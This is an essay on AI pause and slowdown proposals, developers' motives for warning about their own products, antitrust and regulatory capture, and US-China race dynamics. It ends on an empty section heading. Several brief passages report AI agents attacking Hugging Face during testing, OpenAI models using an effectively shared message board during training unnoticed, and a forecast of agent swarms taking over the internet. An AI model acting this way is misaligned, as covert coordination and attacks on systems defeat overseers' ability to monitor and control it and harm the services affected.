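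Sanders has also sponsored a bill to limit the hardware, which he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026. It would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation that expressly ends the moratorium, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. On its own, this bill would let companies keep training on the chips they have. Together with the September bill, it would bring the United States nearer to the last row, though companies could still build abroad.

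The assumption about methods may have become outdated since Belrose wrote. Amodei says AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. If developers can keep using existing models for research during a pause, their methods might improve by more than a factor of 1.5 in six months, even without large training runs. The Sanders and Casar bill tries to prevent this by also halting AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of people.

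Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei wants to slow that process with a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help develop its successors. If each generation takes four months, the wait would extend that to six or seven, so developers would complete about two generations a year instead of three. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using older models during the wait.

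Elon Musk, who endorsed Amodei's call, thinks that research is unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Finished models would then accumulate inside the companies, where outsiders couldn't examine them. Holding back releases also wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing.

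### Who carries on

Belrose thought that a realistic pause would not be international, so the developers who stopped would fall behind those who didn't. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote in November that America's frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, one company that stopped for six months would probably lose its lead, and a six-month national pause would use up between half and all of America's lead over China.

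This assumes that the followers keep up their pace after the leaders stop. They might slow down, because some of their progress comes from copying the leaders. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially if the question is whether Chinese developers would push the frontier much further themselves. Critics of a pause also tend to assume that the developers who take over would be less careful than the ones who stopped, and displacement makes the outcome worse only if that is true.

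According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei would protect the American lead during a slowdown by restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, guarding against theft, and stopping competitors from training models on the answers of American ones. These measures would help a national pause as much as a slowdown.

The difficulty between companies is usually described as a prisoner's dilemma, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a true prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing even when it knows that all the others have stopped, so only a penalty will hold it back. But several leaders describe a different preference. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Demis Hassabis,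 the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries had also paused. In February, Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too.

If AI companies mean it when they say they would pause if their rivals did, each would rather stop together than race alone, but they have no way to verify that the others have stopped. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and good inspection might be enough to solve it. But while no inspection exists, a company can say this without having to act on it, so the statements are weak evidence of what it would do once a rival had actually stopped.

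Competition law is another obstacle. An article in Lawfare, a law and national security magazine, quotes a market-leading company that expects to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably do the same. The article argues that uncertainty about antitrust rules, which forbid many agreements between competitors, discourages such cooperation, and that policymakers could give clearer protection. A pause required by law would avoid this problem because it would not depend on an agreement between companies.

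An international pause needs inspections that all sides trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. One uses security features built into chips, two use monitoring devices attached to chips, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. The paper concludes that countries could eventually verify compliance, but that engineers have not yet built or properly tested much of the technology. More than 1,300 employees of American frontier developers have asked their government to support work on such tools, according to Fist and Khan's *should we pace ai self improvement*. A treaty signed before the tools exist would have much the same weakness as a unilateral pause, because honest parties would stop and others might not.

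The displacement objection doesn't apply to a pause that everyone observes, so thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. If he would not, his case rests on the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, and better inspections would not change his mind.

### What researchers would lose

Safety researchers learn by testing ideas on real systems. Belrose argued that a pause in 2023 would have confined them to GPT-4 and weaker models, and that their work before large language models showed how little they could achieve by theory alone.

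Amodei agrees with her about 2023. He compares safety work on the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, since those models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. But he draws the opposite conclusion about 2026, because current models do misbehave in instructive ways. He believes an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk. He gives no figures for this, and they would be hard for anyone to produce.

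The writer Scott Alexander described a version of this position in 2023. *Pause For Thought*, his summary of the forum debate, used the name "surgical pause" for waiting until AI is close to dangerous before the careful developers use whatever lead they have to pause. Researchers would then have the most relevant models to study, and the lead would be used when it helped most. But someone has to recognise when to pause. People who wait for clear evidence may pause too late, and in Amodei's view the signers of the 2023 letter wanted to pause too early.

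Events at OpenAI in 2026 suggest that researchers still have plenty to learn from existing systems. According to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the company trained models for months while they had access to what was effectively a shared message board, and it noticed only after the attack on Hugging Face. Careful people with more time could have found the board without any new model. But as Belrose argues, weaker models might never have used it for anything that drew attention.

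Every pause in training has this drawback, but a short one does little harm while that backlog lasts. After several years, researchers might still be studying models that nobody intends to build again. PauseAI's plan has the most severe version of this problem, because it asks for proof that systems are safe before anyone may train them. A government could reduce the problem by licensing a few larger training runs under guard, solely for safety research, although developers could also learn from those runs how to build the next generation.

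### Who would enforce it

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, his contribution to the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett argued that a lasting worldwide pause would require something like a global police state. He starts from the falling cost of training. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months.

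At that rate, after five years a developer could match a model that once took 10²⁵ operations with about 1/180 as many. To keep the same ability out of reach, a government would have to lower its threshold to roughly 5.5 × 10²² operations. The plausible range is 5 to 14 months per halving, so the reduction over five years could be anywhere from 20-fold to 4,000-fold. Some methods might improve more slowly during a pause, but the government would still have to keep lowering the threshold.

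The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Nate Soares's organisation, has described what a strict pause might require. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and move clusters of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost roughly half a million dollars when new, and many universities and small companies own clusters of that size, so the controls would reach well beyond the frontier developers. The coalition would also outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer, even if the researchers need only a few chips.

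The Sanders and Casar bill would need less than this at first, because few companies can afford training runs above 10²⁵ operations. But it would still give one department the power to monitor frontier systems from start to finish, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Amodei's plan has drawn the same complaint. According to Freedom Bunker, AI video company co-founder Brivael Le Pogam objects that Amodei worries at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

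Inspecting a data centre is far less intrusive than reading citizens' messages, and Amodei notes that bank supervisors already work alongside bank employees. Courts, legislatures and a requirement to renew the powers every few years could limit abuse. Baker and colleagues also call for safeguards against the concentration of power. These protections seem adequate for a pause that lasts a year or two and affects a dozen companies, but much less adequate for one that lasts decades and has to cover individual researchers. A voluntary pause avoids the risk of abuse but leaves careful companies exposed to everyone who ignores it.

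### The cost of waiting

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and anyone who agrees has to count the people who would die because a pause delayed those cures.

About 60 million people die every year. Suppose advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, and a pause delays this by six months. The delay then leads to 3 million more deaths, which is about 0.04 percent of the 8 billion people alive. So on average, the pause prevents more deaths than it causes if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.04 percentage points.

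| Deaths that AI would prevent each year | Delay | Lives lost to the delay | Necessary fall in the chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 6 months | 3 million | 0.04 points |
| 6 million | 2 years | 12 million | 0.15 points |
| 50 million | 6 months | 25 million | 0.3 points |
| 50 million | 2 years | 100 million | 1.25 points |

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent could easily believe that a two-year pause would lower it by 1.25 percentage points. A reduction that large is impossible if the chance is 0.38 percent, the median superforecaster's estimate in 2022, because it would exceed the whole risk. The table also counts every death equally, although AI might add decades to some lives and months to others.

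The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to draw attention to the dangers of superintelligence, made a fuller calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because everyone alive today will die without a great advance in medicine. For many of the parameter values he tries, the best course is to develop the capability quickly, then pause briefly before using it fully. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Bostrom deliberately counts only people who already exist, and including future generations would favour waiting longer.

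Both calculations assume that a pause delays medical advances by its full length. The delay could be shorter, because PauseAI would exempt narrow systems such as those that detect tumours in scans, and new drugs would still have to go through years of trials. Overhang also shortens the delay. In the first row of the overhang table, developers catch up as soon as the pause ends, so medical advances are delayed by little more than the pause itself. A critic who expects a large overhang therefore can't also claim that a six-month pause would set cures back by years.

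Delay can also protect AI's benefits. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a plan for postponing superintelligence. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo and his co-authors consider a delay necessary to keep AI's disruption from outweighing its benefits. If an uncontrolled system killed everyone, or a bad accident led governments to ban AI altogether, patients would get no cures from it.

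### Whether the motive matters

None of these objections depends on why anyone proposed the pause. Chips would accumulate at the same rate, and a foreign competitor would gain the same six months, whether the senator who stopped the training was afraid or calm. The data-centre moratorium illustrates this, because fear of extinction isn't the only reason to support it. Its text, available from GovInfo, mentions a reported plan to replace at least 600,000 Amazon warehouse workers with robots. A lawmaker who voted for it only to save jobs would still have to answer the same questions about companies moving abroad.

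Fear could matter indirectly, by affecting which kind of pause a government chooses. Frightened lawmakers may want something they can impose at once, and the quickest pause covers only their own country's companies, with no inspectors abroad. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Sanders told reporters he would rather be called an alarmist than be asleep at the wheel. His bill is more careful than that remark might suggest, since it names a condition for ending the pause and makes it American policy to seek international agreements. But the pause would start immediately, without waiting for other countries to agree.

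Fear may also affect how long a pause lasts. If voters supported a pause only while they were frightened, it could end after a quiet year, before anyone had written rules for the restart, which would leave the largest overhang. If they stayed frightened, they might never accept that the conditions for restarting had been met. A government could guard against both problems by setting those conditions, and the size of the first steps afterwards, before the pause begins.

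## Who gains when developers warn about their own products?

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public and warned investors in the filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. By 1 December it had gone public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Many critics suspect that such warnings are good for business. The warnings might advertise how powerful the technology is, lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow, or give competitors an excuse to slow down together.

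### Selling power

Like Andrew Ng, Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that talk of catastrophe can help sell AI. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, jokes that an AI able to wipe out civilisation can surely handle some emails. He says a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", and accepts that the risks may be real.

His own research partly weakens his argument. He studied more than 70 AI commercials and found themes of efficiency and empowerment. Companies advertise help with tasks such as organising a book club, and don't mention extinction. Investors may respond to different messages than television viewers do, but nobody seems to have measured whether extinction warnings make investors pay more.

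Anthropic's share filing is weak evidence either way. Companies have to tell investors about anything that could seriously hurt their shares, and shareholders find it harder to sue over a danger the company disclosed. Anthropic's risk section has 69,800 words and Meta's had 15,600, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Lawyers' caution probably explains some of the difference.

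### Rules that rivals can't afford

Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* gives the hypothetical example of drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that makers of cheap generic drugs can't enter the market.

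Suppose that compulsory audits cost every AI developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but 40 percent for a start-up with $50 million, which gives up. If the start-up would have taken $100 million a year in profit from the large company, the audits leave the large company $80 million a year better off. Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) accuses Amodei of it because Anthropic has voluntarily accepted outside evaluators and wants governments to make its competitors accept them too.

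The accusation depends on which companies have to comply. Lawfare notes that Amodei repeatedly argues for sparing smaller companies not working at the frontier. California's SB 53, a 2025 safety law that Anthropic supported, puts most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Most of such a law would not apply to the start-up in the example. Companies just behind the leaders have more to fear, as do companies that let anyone download their models, which can't take a model back if it later fails a test. Townhall considers Meta the most exposed.

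### Permission to slow down together

Amodei has asked for an antitrust waiver so that frontier developers can discuss joint limits on the pace of development, according to Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Wimbish and Dayen call the companies' coordination "cartelization". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse".

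AI companies could benefit financially from a joint slowdown even if nobody worried about safety. Each company spends billions on its next model partly because its rivals do. If they all waited, each would save money without losing customers to the others, though customers would wait longer for a better product. The savings would help companies that are losing money. Townhall puts Anthropic's losses from 2021 to 2025 at between $10 billion and $15 billion, and says OpenAI is on track to lose about $14 billion in 2026.

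*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that American courts are strict about such agreements. They weigh the benefits of most deals between competitors against the harms, but they usually condemn an agreement to limit output without considering any justification. Even if a court did consider one, it might not accept safety as an excuse. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of antitrust law.

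A company that pauses on its own faces little legal risk, but companies that sign a formal agreement with inspections and penalties face a high risk. Those inspections and penalties are also what would make a pause credible. Public statements may be risky too. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow AI. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

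Felstead wants a narrow mechanism for safety agreements and opposes a general exemption. A company that cared only about safety should be at least as happy with a law that slowed everyone down as with an agreement, because the law would also bind rivals who refuse to cooperate. Amodei partly passes this test. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, which opposes his plan, quotes him as saying that regulating all American frontier companies would be the most effective way to slow down.

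### Baptists and bootleggers

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle proposed a model of how sincere and selfish groups end up supporting the same rule. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the American South. Baptists supported it because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the ban closed their legal competitors for a day. Even if the two groups never met, the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, and the bootleggers could give them money.

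The Baptists could still have been right about drink, but the bootleggers' profits are a reason to look closely at the details of the law, which shut the shops but left people free to buy from bootleggers. A rule that suits both groups may do less for the sincere group's cause than another rule would.

The investor Marc Andreessen applied the "bootleggers and Baptists" model to AI in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He cast people who sincerely fear catastrophe as the Baptists, and company heads who would profit from barriers to competition as the bootleggers. Andreessen himself profits from AI companies and would gain from looser rules.

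Il Foglio says that in Amodei's case the preacher and the bootlegger are the same person. If so, we can infer little about his motives from his support for regulation. A better test is whether he backs measures that would improve safety but cost Anthropic money. Townhall points out that his September essay doesn't mention product liability, which would make companies pay for the harm their products do. Liability grows with the harm, whereas an audit costs every company about the same, so a sincere campaigner might well want both. On the other hand, Amodei says Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. That looks like a commercial sacrifice for a company whose rivals are only months behind, though outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have been ready to start sooner.

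### Sacks and Clark

The best-known quarrel over these motives began on 13 October 2025, when Jack Clark, a co-founder and head of policy at Anthropic, published the essay *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) quotes Clark as writing that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* quotes his description of the technology as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

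David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, replied the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing". He said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas and had a slightly different view in others (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

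Sacks offered no evidence that Clark was pretending to be afraid. His claim about the effect of Clark's warnings seems exaggerated, since many of the states' AI bills deal with things like deepfakes and hiring, which have little to do with Clark's essay. But Clark's answer didn't address regulatory capture, because a company can agree with the government about most things and still want rules that hurt its competitors. Sacks had funded start-ups, the companies he said the rules were damaging, so anyone who dismisses Clark because of his interests should be just as wary of Sacks.

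By September 2026 Sacks had left his White House post. According to Townhall, he told the companies to stop pretending that safety required a suspension of antitrust law, and said they wanted to "form a cartel".

### What doesn't fit

Some people who give warnings lose money by doing so. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would let former employees keep such shares, but he didn't know that when he refused. Jacob Coxon reportedly left Anthropic before his shares vested. The scholarship he once held from an Anthropic investor's foundation, which Townhall stresses, hardly explains why he would give up shares in a company about to go public. These cases are good evidence that the two men are sincere, but weaker evidence about their former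 employers, because a company can profit from the sincere fears of its staff.

Developers have also lobbied against binding rules. OpenAI told European officials in 2022 that its general-purpose systems should not automatically count as high-risk under the EU's planned law. In May 2023 Altman suggested to the US Senate that the government should license powerful models, but two years later he told senators that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* cites him as an example of the industry's superficial support for regulation. That support may have been superficial, but a company that wanted licences to keep out competitors should have kept asking for them. OpenAI's record therefore fits the idea of warnings as advertising better than it fits regulatory capture.

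Campaign spending shows that the AI industry is divided over regulation. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* cites election filings showing that the network received $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The network's nonprofit arm opposes state AI laws, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker*. The rival network, Public First, wants stricter rules. Sledge (2026) analysed both networks' filings for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (see also HR NEWS, 2026).

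| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position | One national set of rules in place of state laws | Stricter rules, and states keep their own laws |
| Known backers | Brockman, Andreessen, Horowitz | Anthropic, Amodei |
| Money raised | $125 million | $80 million by its nonprofit arm, half of it from Anthropic |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | About $8 million against him | About $13 million for him |
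| Spent on the general election by 26 October | $7.4 million | $1.1 million |

Anthropic stipulated that its donations could not be spent on elections, though they may free up other money for them. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they are independent of the networks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).

Bores, a New York legislator who had written one of the first state laws on AI safety, lost his Democratic primary for Congress in June. Sledge calculates that the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on that race. Only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. The campaign finance experts he interviewed think the committees had realised how unpopular AI had become.

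The AI industry's largest campaign network is spending heavily to prevent rules, which it would not do if the industry as a whole were using fear to get them passed. Anthropic's donations fit the accusation of capture, but they fit a sincere desire for the rules equally well. Voters may also have had trouble telling what the money was for. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes ads about two candidates backed by Leading the Future's network. One praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA", and the other called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

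The warnings may also hurt the companies' reputation. An article in Dossier reports that only 27 percent of Americans in a July 2026 Gallup poll trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, and it blames Amodei's "apocalyptic messaging". The poll can't show that he is to blame, and 79 percent of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, which is a reason to distrust the companies whatever they say about extinction. But *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company lists its position on safety as a business risk, saying it could face "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Lawyers' caution may partly explain this disclosure too, but the quarrel with Sacks shows that the risk is real.

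This evidence doesn't rule out a commercial motive. A warning could put off the public and still impress investors, and people with mixed motives often don't know which one they acted on. But the evidence counts against a single explanation for the whole industry.

### When motive matters

Even a purely selfish warning can be true. Suppose someone initially sees a 5 percent chance that a new model is dangerous. If its developer would warn 80 percent of the time when the model is dangerous and 20 percent of the time when it isn't, a warning should raise that estimate to about 17 percent. If the developer would warn 80 percent of the time in either case, because warnings are profitable, the estimate should stay at 5 percent. A critic who proves that the developer is greedy has therefore shown that people should ignore the warning, but still needs other evidence to show that the chance of danger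 is below 5 percent.

Motive matters less when other people can check the claim. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is well documented, because the company published a technical timeline and the research group METR investigated the agents' behaviour. Amodei's forecast in *We Must Pace the Frontier* is harder to check. He worries that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, and Il Foglio complains that he doesn't explain how he reached this conclusion. Anyone who accepts the forecast is mostly trusting his judgement, so it is fair to ask what he might gain. Warnings from people with nothing to sell, such as university researchers, are useful because they don't raise that question, although these people can't see inside the companies either.

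Motive also matters when the person who gives the warning proposes the remedy, because the danger can be real while the remedy favours that person's company. In June 2026 Amodei published an essay on AI policy together with a regulatory framework. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of marketing and of protecting its own dominance.

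The choice of evaluators is an example. Amodei's September essay names METR as the kind of group that should work inside the companies. The American Conservative objects that METR gets some funding from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. It also reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. These ties don't prove that either evaluator would hide a problem, but an evaluator that depends on a company for income has a reason to go easy on it.

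Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, are effective only because the government can punish banks. Amodei's November proposals partly address this. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine new models, and the government could block any that posed an unacceptable risk. Hot Air expects the testers to come from the same small circle of people. Lawmakers could make that less likely by having the government choose and pay the testers.

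The campaign group Fight for the Future distrusts the companies but believes that the danger is real. "We can't really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say," its director, Evan Greer, said in the group's *Statement* (2026), but she added that people should take seriously their claim that the technology is dangerous. These views are consistent if the case for regulation rests on evidence other than the billionaires' word, and Greer does point to harm that AI companies have already done. She wants Congress to pass strict rules on the advice of independent experts and the communities most affected, without undermining open models or entrenching the largest companies.

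## Does fear of losing to a rival distort AI policy as well?

Fear can also be used to argue for speed. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, a reporter asked President Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He blamed the warnings on "negative forces" that he didn't identify. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, accepted that AI needed some guardrails but said losing America's edge over China would threaten national security. He added that "we don't need everybody to panic right now".

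### Two grave and uncertain losses

Trump's argument, like the extinction warnings, is about an enormous and perhaps permanent loss that has never happened and whose likelihood nobody can calculate. Trump didn't explain what China would do if it won, how anyone would know the race was over, or how much a given safety rule would slow American companies down. Marc Andreessen went further in his 2023 essay, writing that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance", as quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That is a stronger claim than the extinction statement's, which only put AI on a list of serious dangers.

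The expected-loss rule also applies to the danger of losing to a rival, and any added risk of accidents counts against going faster. This fear can lead to probability neglect too. Someone who vividly imagines foreign domination may oppose a two-week safety test as fiercely as a ten-year ban, even though the test is very unlikely to make America lose its lead.

Whether fear slows AI down depends on what people are afraid of. In most of the experiments on fear, frightened people chose the safer option, but someone who mainly fears losing to a rival sees moving fast as the safer option.

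### When haste looks safer

Suppose two countries, A and B, each decide whether to develop AI slowly or to race. The table gives invented scores for each outcome, with A's score first.

| | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | 10, 10 | 0, 7 |
| **A races** | 7, 0 | 4, 4 |

Both countries do best if both go slowly. If A is sure that B will go slowly, A should do the same, because 10 is better than 7. If A is sure that B will race, A should race too, because 4 is better than 0. If A thinks the chances are even, going slowly scores 5 on average and racing scores 5.5, so A races, even though it would prefer that nobody did. B reasons the same way, so both race and score 4. Each sees the other racing and concludes that it was right to be afraid.

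Maximin, the rule Sunstein proposed for catastrophes, also favours racing here, because the worst score from racing is 4 and the worst from going slowly is 0. People usually cite this rule in support of caution.

With these scores, A has to be at least 57 percent sure of B before going slowly is the better choice. How much trust A needs depends on what it fears and whether it can check what B is doing.

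| What changes | New scores | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | As above | 57% |
| Losing looks catastrophic | Going slowly alone scores −10 | 82% |
| A race looks catastrophic | Racing against a racer scores 1 | 25% |
| Inspectors catch nine cheats in ten | Going slowly alone averages 2.7, and racing alone averages 4.3 | 19% |

The last row assumes that a country can still join the race after catching its rival racing, and that it then gets 3 while the cheating rival gets 4.

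Fear of the rival and fear of the technology thus push in opposite directions. If a country believes a two-sided race would ruin everyone, making it as bad as losing (−10 each), it does better to go slowly as long as there is any chance that the other side will too.

Trump's remark suggests a different set of scores, in which winning alone is the best outcome. If winning alone scores 12, the two countries are in a true prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust makes going slowly the better choice. Inspection still helps because a country caught cheating early doesn't win, which lowers the trust needed to 20 percent.

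All of this assumes that the honest side can catch up with a side that cheats. If self-improving AI could turn a few weeks' head start into a permanent lead, detecting the cheating would not help. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, argues that traditional arms control is poorly suited to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Jacob Coxon told the Associated Press that it "should be easy to cooperate" with China on slowing down. By the scores above, cooperation is easy once the two sides trust each other, but he didn't explain how they would build that trust.

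### Talking about a race

A leader who announces that his country must win the AI race gives the other side a reason to hurry, because each side's choice depends on what it expects from the other. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) argues that talk of a race is dangerous, as well as the race itself. The dangers it describes include developers cutting corners on safety and governance, and a greater risk of conflict. The argument is plausible, but governments also judge each other by what they do. American limits on chip exports would probably have alarmed Beijing even without speeches about winning.

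In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde used the term securitisation for turning an issue into a matter of national survival. Someone with authority declares that a threat endangers the existence of something people value, such as the nation. If the audience accepts this, leaders can take measures that people would not normally tolerate, such as secrecy or skipping the usual debate. The threat may be real. The theory describes how leaders get permission to act and leaves open whether they should have it.

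Both kinds of AI alarm can work this way. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. On the other side, Sanders and Casar would send people to prison for violating their ban. Trump's remark fits the theory less well, because he invoked a danger to the nation mainly as a reason to leave companies alone, rather than to claim emergency powers.

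Companies helped to spread the idea of a race through newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings, according to Transformer. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, published a letter telling Trump that America had to win the AI war. By November 2026 he was Meta's chief AI officer and was warning that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

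Critics who suspect that extinction warnings serve companies' commercial interests should be equally suspicious of talk about a race, since a company that persuades officials they are in one can hope for contracts and lighter rules. But we can't work out how many officials the idea persuaded from who spread it. Few experiments have tested race framing, and the evidence that it changes AI policy is weaker than the evidence on how extinction headlines affect readers.

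### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, began because scientists were afraid of a rival, Germany. Chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom in December 1938. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. The fear was reasonable at the time, although by 1942 Germany had decided against an all-out effort to build a bomb.

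Richard Rhodes describes in *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986) how an American intelligence mission went through a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg in late 1944 and concluded that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, remarked to an army officer that the United States would not have to use its own. The officer replied that if the United States had such a weapon, it would use it.

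Work on the bomb continued, and the first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, after learning that the Germans had given up their bomb program. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled that some colleagues stayed out of curiosity, some because they hoped to end the war with Japan sooner, and some because they worried about their careers.

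Starting the project was a sound decision by the process test, because officials had evidence that a German bomb was possible. Continuing it is harder to judge, because the war with Japan was a new reason and people still argue about whether it was a good one. But the government did not stop when the original reason had gone. A government that starts a race to AGI should therefore decide in advance what would end it, as it should with a pause.

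### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans feared a Soviet lead in missiles that did not exist. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged these estimates by boasting about mass-producing missiles. John F. Kennedy, then a senator, accused the Eisenhower administration of letting the country fall behind. The historian Christopher Preble shows in *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap* (2004) how useful this charge was to Kennedy politically.

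In September 1961, after a year of satellite photographs, US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of the current Soviet force to between 10 and 25 missile launchers, which meant the United States was ahead. The mistake about Soviet missiles had been corrected within four years, but Kennedy's government still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Many historians think Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly because he was so far behind.

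We can't judge from these two cases how often fear of a rival is justified, because both are well known for the very reason that the fear turned out to be exaggerated. Governments also underestimate their rivals. In September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, the Central Intelligence Agency still thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953.

China's progress in AI is easier to measure than Soviet missiles were, because Chinese companies release many of their best models for anyone to test. Outsiders can say much less about models that a company or an army does not release.

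### From warning to start-up

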